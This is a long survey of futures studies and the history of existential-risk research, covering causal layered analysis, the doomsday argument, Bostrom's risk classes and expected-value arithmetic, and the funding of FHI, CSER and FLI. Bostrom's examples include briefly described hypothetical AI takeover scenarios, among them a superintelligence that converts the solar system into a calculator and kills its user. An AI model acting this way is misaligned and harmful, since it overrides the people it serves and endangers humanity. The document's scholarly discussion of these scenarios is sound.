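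Inayatullah (2010), in *Theory and practice in transformation*, replied that Riedy had made five errors, including confusing two Indian traditions, ignoring work that applies the layers to a person's inner life, and calling the method cultural when it also covers data and systems. Inayatullah also complained that integral futurists had defined his method in their own terms and then ranked it below theirs. He saw no need for a battle because, in his view, different methods suit different people and occasions.

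Riedy's main criticism mostly holds despite this reply. A method can include data and still rank culture above it, and Inayatullah had already said that he valued depth more. In the climate example, there is no general reason to think that a metaphor explains more than the price of coal. Riedy is less convincing when he adds that some workshop participants may be unable to examine their own worldview because they have not reached a high enough stage of personal development. Discussing similar claims, Virmajoki asks what follows if someone at the wrong stage uses a method and gets useful results. He thinks the whole debate produced a lot of argument and little insight.

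### Is futures studies a science?

Masini wrote in 1997 that futures studies "cannot be described as scientific" because its object, the future, does not exist yet, though she thought its methods were sophisticated and useful to the sciences.

Virmajoki considers it less of a problem that researchers cannot observe the future, because historians and evolutionary biologists cannot observe their subjects either and reason from indirect evidence. H. G. Wells made much the same comparison in 1902, when he hoped for an "inductive future" to match the geologists' past. The comparison has a weakness, though, because a fossil is an effect of the animal that left it, whereas nothing today is an effect of the year 2060. Forecasters can work only from causes, and people can still change some of them, perhaps because they have read the forecast.

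Scholars have also made other proposals for what the field should be. Virmajoki reports that the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto called it a design science in 2001, because its core task is to connect actions with the futures people want. For example, it might produce the rule that a town should raise its quay if it wants to keep its harbour and expects the sea to rise by half a metre. Engineers can test this rule, although nobody can test the wish to keep the harbour. In 2020 Alex Fergnani and Thomas Chermack urged futurists to build theories about how foresight exercises work and to collect data to test them. Virmajoki finds both proposals too narrow. He says that researchers sometimes only want to understand how people think about the future, and that a single theory of foresight exercises would leave out central parts of the field.

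He would rather judge each method by its goal. On this view, being unable to forecast is not a flaw in causal layered analysis, just as leaving out myths is not a flaw in a forecast of next quarter's sales. This rule is sensible, but it should not excuse a method from being tested. If the goal is to open up new policies, someone has to check whether groups that use the method think of more or better policies than similar groups that don't. Fergnani and Chermack's programme would help with this, even if it covers only part of the field.

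Goals can also be unclear. Virmajoki points out that a "desirable future" could mean one that people want now or one that future generations would want. Researchers can study what people want now, but it seems arrogant to assume that today's values should decide. Deferring to future generations is more modest, but researchers can't ask them what they want. Defining a catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential raises the same difficulty.

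### The Anti-Futures Triangle

Interpretive methods are now common in work for companies and governments, which often aims to get an organisation to act. Inayatullah devised a simpler tool, the Futures Triangle, which shows change as the result of three forces: the pull of an attractive future, the push of present trends and the weight of the past.

In February 2026 Patel and Lim published an inverted version of the Futures Triangle, the Anti-Futures Triangle, in the *Journal of Futures Studies*. In it, feared futures push an organisation into a defensive position, nostalgia pulls it backwards and present constraints weigh it down. They also describe five stages of decline, from Restorationists, who want the old days back, through Defenders, Reactionaries and Fatalists to Dystopian Destroyers.

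The main example is an imaginary insurance company. After a minor official inquiry into its use of artificial intelligence, the company requires three executives' signatures for even trivial experiments and spends nearly all its money on business as usual. A facilitator first has staff write down which future they find painful, what they miss about the past and what makes change feel impossible. An image generator then turns the main fears into pictures, and the staff discuss whose perspective is missing from them. Finally, they choose a future they prefer, work backwards from it to the present and pick some small, reversible projects.

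Patel and Lim expect employees to feel safer about taking risks, by at least 0.3 standard deviations, after about six to twelve months. They report no trial of the method, so this figure is a target. They acknowledge that image generators can produce false content and encode bias, and they want people to check the pictures.

The triangle is most useful for showing how fear, nostalgia and rigid rules can reinforce one another. But it gives a facilitator no way to tell a paralysing fear from a justified one. In the example, the insurer's compliance staff look like Defenders, and they would look the same if the next experiment were about to ruin thousands of customers. To tell the difference, the company would need to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it could be.

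## How existential risk became a subject of its own, 1996–2013

By the early 1990s, scientists knew of several ways humanity might end, but different people studied each one. Atmospheric scientists modelled nuclear winter, astronomers looked for asteroids, and virologists worried about new diseases. A few writers had listed the dangers together, including H. G. Wells, briefly, in 1902 and Isaac Asimov in a 1979 book, *A Choice of Catastrophes*. But a list does not show how likely humanity is to survive all the dangers, or which should take priority. From 1996, a handful of authors tried to answer these questions for every threat at once.

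### Leslie and the doomsday argument

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie surveyed threats to humanity's survival in *The End of the World* (1996). He put the chance that humanity would die out within five centuries at 30 per cent, as Bostrom (2009) reports in *The Future of Humanity*. Leslie based this figure partly on particular dangers and partly on the doomsday argument, which uses no facts about any danger.

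Suppose you hold ticket number 7 in a raffle and don't know whether the organisers sold ten tickets or a thousand. A number as low as 7 is much more likely if they sold ten, so your ticket is evidence that they did. Leslie treats each person's place in the order of human births as a ticket number.

Beard and Torres illustrate the argument with two possible totals for all the humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 100 trillion. Between 60 and 100 billion people have been born so far, so suppose your number is 100 billion. Suppose also that, before considering your number, you give the smaller total a 1 per cent chance and the larger one 99 per cent.

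1. If 200 billion people will ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen one has your number is 1 in 200 billion. If 100 trillion will live, it is 1 in 100 trillion, which is 500 times smaller.
2. Your number therefore multiplies the odds on the smaller total by 500. They go from 1 to 99 up to 500 to 99.
3. The probability of the smaller total is now 500/599, or about 83 per cent.

At roughly 130 million births a year, the remaining 100 billion people would be born in less than 800 years. But the result depends on the starting estimate. Someone who first gave the smaller total a one-in-a-million chance would end up giving it about one in 2,000.

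The main objection is that nobody drew us at random from all the people who will ever live, most of whom do not exist yet. Some critics add that we were 500 times more likely to exist if there will be 500 times as many people, which cancels the factor of 500 and brings the probability back to 1 per cent. Bostrom has rejected that reply because the same reasoning would have made us almost certain, before any astronomer had looked, that the universe is full of observers.

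It is also unclear who should be counted. If our distant descendants change so much that they no longer count as the same kind of observer, the count could end without anyone dying. And a hunter who used the argument 10,000 years ago would have expected humanity to end early and been wrong. Defenders can answer that any argument from probability misleads a few people, and that most of the people who could ever use this one would be right.

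Leslie thought quantum physics weakened the doomsday argument. If chance events have yet to settle how many people will live, we are like ticket holders in a raffle whose organisers have not decided how many tickets to sell. Beard and Torres write that reasoning of this kind is widely accepted in the field, but in 2002 Bostrom called the doomsday argument highly controversial and thought it a mistake to apply it to our actual situation.

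### Rees and the early estimates

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, covered many of the same dangers in *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. He gave civilisation no better than an even chance of lasting to 2100. Beard and Torres think this number has little scientific value, but they credit the book with drawing scholars and the public to the subject.

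Bostrom later described Rees's figure as the odds that *humanity* would survive the century. Rees had written about civilisation, which could collapse and still leave hundreds of millions of people alive. The slip is surprising because researchers in the field put so much weight on the difference between recoverable and unrecoverable disasters.

Leslie put the risk of extinction within 500 years at 30 per cent, Rees put the risk of a collapse within 100 years at 50 per cent, and in 2002 Bostrom proposed "25 per cent or more" for any existential disaster, with no time limit. Because these estimates cover different outcomes and periods, they support one another less than they seem to. Bostrom also pointed out that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

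### Bostrom's classification

Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when his paper "Existential Risks" came out in March 2002. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a small peer-reviewed journal that had started a few years earlier as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He complained in the paper that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

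He argued that existential risk needed to be a separate subject because people have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error, which cannot work for human extinction. Builders switch to brick after a city burns, and doctors learn from one epidemic how to contain the next, but nobody can learn from extinction afterward. Most of the people who would benefit from preventing it also do not exist yet, so they cannot vote or pay for the work.

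He sorted existential disasters by how they turn out. He defined three of his four classes by reference to "posthumanity", his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater abilities than ours.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Someone deliberately releases tiny robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere |
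| Crunch | People survive but never reach posthumanity | Civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild because the easily mined coal and metals are gone |
| Shriek | A posthuman society arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One person's mind, copied into a computer, makes itself far cleverer than everyone else and takes over |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses what people value | Beings that never waste time on play outcompete those that do |

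Because Bostrom classified risks by outcome, the same cause can appear in more than one class. A badly programmed superintelligence might kill everyone (a bang) or run the world forever according to a foolish goal (a shriek).

People who don't want a posthuman future can agree that bangs are terrible, but they have less reason to accept the rest of the list. One of the crunches is "technological arrest", in which the necessary inventions prove too hard. Bostrom concluded that "without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil". That follows from his definition, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous a simpler way of life would be.

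Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) lists "bangs", sudden disasters that would cause human extinction, in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered disease. Natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming come last. Bostrom offered the order only as a basis for discussion, and parts of it now look dated. No one has built anything like the self-copying robots imagined in the first scenario. Researchers now commonly treat artificial intelligence and engineered diseases as the leading threats.

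Bostrom also looked for indirect evidence about humanity's chances of survival. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, despite the great number of planets. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson calls this step the Great Filter. It may be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins. Bostrom thought it would be bad news if scientists found life on Mars that had begun independently. The discovery would show that life begins fairly easily, so the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us, perhaps because civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

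He did not show how he derived a probability of at least 25 per cent from such arguments or from his list of dangers. He called the figure his subjective opinion and added that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were 1 per cent.

### Maxipok and good-story bias

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which he called "maxipok", for people who want to help humanity as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. If one policy gave humanity a 90 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster, and another gave 89 per cent but would also end poverty, maxipok would favour the first.

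Bostrom distinguished maxipok from "maximin", an older rule under which people choose the action with the best worst case. Some existential risks will always remain, so the worst case is extinction whatever anyone does. Bostrom concluded that people who followed maximin would party, because they would choose whatever is best if extinction is about to happen.

Unlike a future workshop, Maxipok treats all okay futures alike and leaves the choice between them to later generations. People with different ideals can therefore cooperate more easily, but they still have to agree on which outcomes are okay, and Bostrom's list of shrieks shows how much they could disagree. He presented the rule as a first suggestion and accepted that people have other moral aims.

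He suggested a policy to go with the rule, "differential technological development". He doubted that governments could completely ban a profitable technology, so he wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that vaccines, for example, would arrive before biological weapons. He thought getting superintelligence early would be good, despite its dangers, because it could help with the other risks.

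He also warned readers against "good-story bias". People get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, which need characters who can struggle against the danger. A robot army that heroes defeat makes a better film than a disaster that kills everyone without warning. People may therefore overestimate how realistic the robot war is and dismiss the duller disaster.

Bostrom gave no data for this warning, and it would be a mistake to treat a scenario as likely because it is dull. But the warning is useful to anyone who writes scenarios, since planners tend to remember the vivid ones. It also applies to his own examples, at least one of which makes a very good story. In it, people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

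### What Bostrom took from futures research

The 2002 paper has 104 references, and few are to work in futures studies. Bostrom cited *Global Trends 2015*, a foresight report by the US National Intelligence Council, on the danger of engineered viruses. He also cited his own 1998 article on superintelligence in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*. He drew on Thomas Schelling, a Cold War strategist who had worked at RAND, for the idea that a state may deliberately make its weapons riskier to frighten an opponent. He did not cite Herman Kahn, Fred Polak, Bertrand de Jouvenel or *The Limits to Growth*. More than twenty of the references are to writing on nanotechnology, superintelligence, the copying of minds into computers and similar transhumanist subjects.

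He did not use the field's methods either, and ranked the dangers himself without a Delphi panel. He explained what he meant by a best estimate in terms of betting odds, an idea he took from Hanson. He admitted that betting would not work here, because no one could collect on a winning bet on human extinction.

Bostrom explained his attitude to other kinds of futures thinking more fully in "The Future of Humanity", which he circulated in 2007. He wrote that the future has often served as a "projection screen for our hopes and fears" or a banner for political movements. He saw nothing wrong with this, or with stories about dragons, but he would consider only claims meant to be literally plausible. This excluded most of what the interpretive tradition studies. Polak would have objected, because he thought an image of the future could change what happened even if nobody believed it literally.

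Bostrom also defended prediction. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz had argued that people can prepare for the future without predicting it accurately, by learning from experience and building adaptable institutions. Bostrom replied that experience only helps someone who can predict that its lessons will still apply, and that nobody can design an adaptable institution without some idea of what it will have to adapt to. He is right that planning always involves some prediction. But Crow and Sarewitz could accept this and still doubt that anyone can forecast nanotechnology decades ahead, which is much harder than predicting that old lessons will still apply.

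Bostrom took his main tool for looking ahead from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who studied machines that nobody could build yet by asking whether the laws of physics allow them. Bostrom added the conjecture that, if research never stops, people will eventually gain every important ability that some possible technology could give them. De Jouvenel's test for a futurible was stricter, because it also required a believable route from the present. Drexler's test can reveal a danger much earlier, which matters if people would get no second chance. But it cannot distinguish a threat twenty years away from one two thousand years away.

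Bostrom grouped humanity's long-term prospects into extinction, repeated collapse, a permanent plateau and posthumanity. He thought endless cycles of collapse were unlikely, because whatever caused them would have to be strong enough to bring down every civilisation, however well prepared, but never strong enough to kill everyone.

Bostrom wrote that *The Limits to Growth* and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* had predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. This is roughly fair to Ehrlich, but the main forecast in *The Limits to Growth* was for a date that had not yet arrived, so Bostrom dismissed the best-known futures study of global collapse too early.

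### The arithmetic of 2013

In 2013 Bostrom used a calculation to support the claim that preventing existential risks should come first. He assumed that one billion people will live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸) would then save an expected 10⁸, or 100 million, lives. Bostrom described this as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

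His larger calculation contains a mistake. He estimated that there could be at least 10⁵² future lives if people settle other galaxies and run minds on computers.

1. He gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives.
2. He reduced the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.
3. The product is 10³⁰ lives.

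Bostrom wrote that the reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the error in *help me understand this expected value calculation*. One of them wondered whether he had used the old British billion, which is a million million, but that does not give the correct figure either.

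The correct figure would have made his case look stronger, so the error doesn't weaken his argument. But the conclusion is the same whether the answer is 10²⁰ or 10³⁰. Once someone multiplies by a number as large as 10⁵², the details matter little, and nearly any reduction in the risk, however small, will seem better than nearly anything else a person could do.

The more modest calculation has a less obvious problem. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to produce all 10¹⁶ lives. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the risk per century to about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many researchers put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. The tiny reduction in Bostrom's example could therefore require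 an enormously lower risk in every century to come.

If the risk is instead 20 per cent in every century, and people today can change only their own century's risk, then avoiding extinction now gives humanity about five more centuries on average. With a billion lives per century, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves an expected 50 lives rather than 100 million.

Bostrom could reply that the danger will pass. In "The Future of Humanity" he gave several reasons why the next few centuries might be unusually dangerous. After that, superintelligent machines might guide civilisation more safely, people might live on many planets, and the most dangerous inventions would already have been made. If the risk then stays close to zero, the same small reduction is worth nearly the full 100 million lives. So the value of the work depends heavily on a forecast about the distant future, which many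 people in futures studies doubted anyone could make.

Either way, the arithmetic implies that the field should focus on lowering the chance of extinction or permanent collapse. By the conservative calculation, cutting that chance by 10⁻⁸ does a hundred times as much good as saving a million people for certain. A famine that kills a billion people matters mainly for those deaths and for any damage to humanity's chances of recovering. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom had used similar reasoning to favour safety over speed. He argued that each year's delay in settling space loses a vast number of possible lives, but an existential disaster loses nearly all of them.

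Thorstad's work also gives a good reason to study all the threats together. He re-examined a $250 billion programme to make extinction by disease 1 per cent less likely. In one version of the original calculation, the programme saved a year of life for $18 to $50. When Thorstad added the risk from other causes, the result depended on the total. If the total risk is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because many of the people saved from the disease, or their descendants, would soon die of something else. If it is only 1 per cent, the cost hardly changes. A disease specialist cannot tell which figure applies without knowing about the other dangers.

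### Three accounts of where the field came from

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier places existential risk within the history of transhumanism. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, she finds that transhumanists' pictures of posthuman life have ranged from utopias to warnings of catastrophe, and that preventing existential risk is one of their changing themes. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, she describes one transhumanist idea of progress as the rational adding up of individual interests over the long term, a description that closely fits Bostrom's calculations.

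*Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) traces transhumanism to the 1920s, when the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal hoped that socialism and biology would let people direct their own evolution and eventually settle the solar system. Liberal versions replaced the socialist one after the Second World War. By the 1990s, the best-known transhumanists were Max More, a libertarian who rejected state sovereignty, and Bostrom.

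Documents support this account for Bostrom. His 2002 paper began as a talk to the nanotechnology enthusiasts of the Foresight Institute, and he suggested it might become one of the institute's white papers. He published it in a transhumanist journal and defined three of his four classes of risk by what happens to posthumanity. The account fits Leslie and Rees less well, since they were not part of the transhumanist movement. Bostrom called Leslie's book excellent, cited it repeatedly and thanked Leslie for comments on the paper, so the new subject had at least one important source outside transhumanism.

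Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes the stronger claim that transhumanists turned to safety to make their goals respectable. Her evidence includes a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to concentrate on safe technology and give up its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots". But Drexler had written about the dangers of nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and Bostrom had given his talk in April 2001, so concern about disaster was present in these circles long before Hughes gave his advice. Gleiberman may still be right that the emphasis on safety later helped transhumanists win support.

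Thomas Moynihan's history of the idea of extinction starts much earlier. He argues that people could not really worry about extinction until the Enlightenment, when they began to separate it from the religious end of the world. A religious apocalypse completes a plan and brings justice, whereas extinction leaves nobody to judge whether anything was just. Even some people who accepted that humans could die out did not see this as a permanent loss. The French philosopher Denis Diderot supposed that nature would eventually produce humans again.

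This explains how the idea became thinkable, but people had it for some two centuries before anyone built a field around it. Beard and Torres suggest some conditions for the field that came later. Darwin treated humans as part of nature, and scientists did not agree on anything that could kill everyone until after 1945. Many geologists also doubted that worldwide catastrophes had ever happened. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1990 scientists identified the crater in Mexico. Leslie's book came out six years later. Bostrom's link to the Enlightenment is also partly documented, since he described transhumanism as an outgrowth of it.

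The case that existential-risk research descends from Cold War futures research rests mostly on resemblance. Bostrom and the analysts at RAND both gave probabilities to events that had never happened, and both compared disasters that most people preferred not to think about. But these habits had other sources. Subjective probability was standard in philosophy and economics by 2002, and Beard and Torres think the early field learned from concerned scientists to trace each danger from cause to catastrophe. Missing citations cannot prove that Bostrom absorbed nothing from Kahn, especially as he cites *Dr. Strangelove*, which partly satirises Kahn. Still, if the field had grown out of futures studies, its founding paper would probably have used at least one of the older field's methods or discussed one of its main thinkers.

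There are two indirect links. Later transhumanists praised the futurologist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, as a pioneer. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* has a chapter called "The Limits to Growth", in which he argues that nanotechnology and the resources of space could push those limits much further out. The next chapter, "Engines of Destruction", is about what the same technology could do as a weapon and covers much of the danger that Bostrom put at the top of his list in 2002.

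## Research centres, funders and journals, 2005–2026

In 2002 the study of existential risk had a definition and a classification, but no department, no budget and hardly any staff. Nick Bostrom began to change this in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. It started with money for three years and lasted nineteen. Other centres followed, and a few rich donors paid for much of their work. Futures studies had depended on students, clients and membership fees, which limited what futurists could study but also made their field harder to close down.

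### The Future of Humanity Institute

James Martin, a British computing consultant and author, provided the initial funding for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He thought humanity was in a "make or break century" and had endowed a school at Oxford to study its problems. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that FHI's role in the school was to scan the horizon for long-term, overarching issues, while other groups took more specific ones. Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities, is ordinary work in foresight, but the school assigned it to a group led by a philosopher.

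At first FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they could not always choose their subjects. The European Union paid for their first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. The subject suited Bostrom's transhumanist interests, but Sandberg, who worked there, says the group also used the project to make room for questions it cared about more. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković published their book of essays with that title. Artificial intelligence (AI) was then one topic among several.

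The later focus on AI was partly accidental. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). The book was a bestseller, and FHI's income rose steeply afterwards.

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin's school, for a programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
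| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors together gave a little over £4 million. The 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy was more than three times as large. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation close to effective altruism, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

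Amlin had brought FHI a practical problem. Insurers mostly use the same few computer models to estimate their losses from natural disasters, so if a model is wrong, many companies could fail in the same year. Olaf Helmer's expert panels at RAND had a similar weakness, because experts who agreed could all be making the same mistake. By 2015, FHI and Amlin had developed a way to score this danger, but Sandberg admits that the work was not a natural fit, and another Oxford institute later took it over.

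### Why it closed

Just before the pandemic, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had about 40 staff. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, its official home, stopped it from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. In a statement quoted in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024), the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason.

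The only detailed explanation therefore comes from FHI's side. Sandberg complains of rigid rules and slow decisions. One FHI administrator invented a unit of effort, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which is how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. But Sandberg also admits that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged several times how its messages would come across, and did not reorganise well as it grew.

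He lists FHI's short contracts among its strengths and may have overlooked them as another cause of friction. FHI hired people for two or three years and offered perhaps 30 per cent of them an extension. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but the faculty had to process a constant stream of appointments.

Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and then froze it.

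### Three more centres

Seth Baum, a risk researcher, and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in the United States in 2011. Although GCRI is a small think tank with no university backing, Jehn and colleagues found that Baum and David Denkenberger had the most publications on catastrophic risk. Denkenberger, an engineer, leads the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter.

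The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made his fortune from Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became its first executive director.

Tallinn also helped the physicist Max Tegmark and others start the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. FLI both raises money and makes grants. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on AI safety, and FHI's $1.8 million came from FLI's first round of grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI tokens worth several hundred million dollars, far more than FHI ever received.

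When Jehn and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2025, they listed ALLFED, GCRI, CSER and FHI as the affiliations of many of its most productive authors. Of these, only FHI had dissolved. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. AI companies and government agencies also employ people to work on questions that FHI helped to raise, so the academic centres matter less to job seekers in 2026 than they did in 2016.

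### Effective altruism and its money

Beard and Torres trace the growth of effective altruism to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who decided to give away a large part of his income and co-founded Giving What We Can for people who wanted to do the same. Members first looked for the best ways to fight poverty, especially by treating tropical diseases, and turned to extinction only later. They had learned from the philosopher Peter Singer that our duty to help strangers does not weaken with distance, and some concluded that this applies to distance in time as well. Most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet, so they reasoned that protecting the future might be the best way to help people. The view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority is called longtermism.

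Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each problem is. If a thousand researchers work on one danger and ten work on another that is half as bad but equally tractable, one more researcher will probably achieve more by working on the smaller danger. According to Beard and Torres, many effective altruists favoured AI safety because far fewer people were working on it than on climate change and nuclear security, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

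Beard and Torres think money was perhaps the effective altruism movement's most significant contribution. They credit the movement with helping to found CSER and FLI and with supporting FHI, though its support for FHI came late. According to Sandberg, whose figures leave out research grants such as the European Union's, Martin's school provided 60 per cent of FHI's funds between 2005 and 2016 and Amlin another 20 per cent. CSER also had money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which is not part of effective altruism. The movement made an existing field much larger, and the field came to depend on its money. Critics later asked how that dependence had affected the research.

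### How futures studies supports itself

Futures studies has never had a donor on this scale. The World Futures Studies Federation, a membership body dating from 1973, holds conferences and courses but cannot pay for a large research team. The Association of Professional Futurists serves people who practise foresight for a living. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, also mention applied degrees and professional certificates in the subject. Jim Dator's programme in Hawai'i trained Sohail Inayatullah, among others.

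Consultancy goes back to the RAND forecasters. In 1968 Helmer helped set up the Institute for the Future, which studied the future for civilian clients. Theodore Gordon, his partner in the 1964 Delphi study, founded a firm called the Futures Group in 1971.

No single faculty or foundation could close a field organised in this way. But a supermarket chain that will pay for scenarios of how people shop in 2040 has little reason to pay for a study of human extinction, since preventing extinction would help its competitors just as much. Donors can pay for research that no client would buy, but they cannot make a university keep an institute. FHI had no degree programme to make it useful to Oxford. The doctoral students it funded from 2018 were taking degrees in law, engineering, zoology and other subjects, so the university could close FHI without closing a course.

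Neither field is secure in universities. *A bibliometric review of scientific theory in futures and foresight* (Münch and Von Der Gracht, 2021) searched 47,049 articles in 22 journals for uses of scientific theory and found 151 matches, only 28 of which applied theories from other disciplines. The search terms probably missed some articles, but the result supports the complaint that futures studies has not joined the social-science establishment. Häggström and Rhodes wrote in their 2019 *Guest editorial* that the study of existential risk was not yet an established discipline either.

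The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm accommodates both subjects. It hosts a project on climate ethics and future generations, which a Swedish research foundation funds. One of the project's volumes includes an essay by Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard of CSER on whether we owe the past a future. However, many of the other contributors are moral philosophers, so the institute's name is weak evidence that anyone there combined extinction research with the methods of futures studies.

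### Testing the three waves

Beard and Torres divide catastrophic-risk research up to 2020 into three waves, which differ in their definitions, values, classifications and methods. In the first wave, researchers influenced by transhumanism mostly studied hazards one at a time, tracing how each could end humanity or ruin its potential.

In the second wave, effective altruists thought more in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This changed what counts as a catastrophe. For example, a world dictatorship might look certain to last forever but collapse by luck after two centuries. Under Bostrom's definition, this would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have recovered its potential. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed a definition in 2015 under which the catastrophe would have happened when the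 dictatorship took power, because the expected value of the future dropped sharply then. They called the opposite kind of event, which sharply raises expected value, an "existential hope". This was the second wave's closest equivalent to Fred Polak's images of the future, although it was defined by a calculation rather than a picture.

In the third wave, researchers asked why societies are vulnerable. In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER proposed describing a global catastrophe by the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. In a nuclear winter, farming fails, soot in the upper atmosphere spreads the damage, and people may have stored too little food. A huge volcanic eruption could do much the same damage despite its different cause, so the same food reserves would help in both cases. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher,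 complained that researchers preferred "sexy" risks, such as asteroids and superintelligent machines, to slow, messy ones, such as soil erosion and overpopulation.

These waves fit ideas better than institutions. FHI fits the first wave in that Bostrom founded it and its first large project was about human enhancement. But its first funder, Martin, worried about many interwoven problems, as third-wave researchers do, and effective altruists later paid for its expansion. Beard and Torres credit effective altruism with helping to found CSER, yet Avin's group there produced one of the third wave's main classifications. Beard and Torres also cite a 2014 paper by Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh as an early example of the third wave, but Baum had founded GCRI three years earlier, when the second wave was just beginning.

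Beard and Torres expected some of this. They warn that the waves are not social groups, that many people moved between them, and that no wave replaced the one before. The warning is sensible, but it means that almost no fact about an institution could count against the scheme. Both are close to the third wave, and they credit Torres with starting one of its lines of research, on the kinds of people who might deliberately or accidentally destroy the world.

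Publication counts are a better test of whether the field widened, and those collected by Jehn and colleagues are consistent with that account. General conceptual work and governance dominated from 2000 to 2010. Subjects then became more varied, and a group of papers on food security and global resilience appeared in 2015. But Beard and Torres present the third wave as a product of contact with other disciplines, whereas Jehn and colleagues trace the food research directly to the field's own founding texts. AI, the main subject of the second wave, still has the most papers, followed closely by climate change.

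### Four special issues

Futures journals published work on human survival before any of these centres existed. In *Introduction*, Baum and Tonn (2015) cite a 2003 issue of *World Futures* on "survival research" and 2011 work on a "global megacrisis" in the *Journal of Futures Studies* by William Halal and Michael Marien, who wrote the taxonomy of futurists. Four special issues then gave catastrophic-risk researchers much more space.

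| Issue | Editors and their backgrounds | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| *Futures*, 2009 | Bruce Tonn (planning) and Donald MacGregor (psychology) | Nuclear war, pandemics, falling birth rates, public beliefs about extinction |
| *Futures*, 2015 | Seth Baum (risk research) and Bruce Tonn | Refuges, emergency food, nuclear winter, AI |
| *Futures*, 2018 | Adrian Currie (philosophy of science) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (genetics) | Slow collapses, geoengineering, biosecurity, communication |
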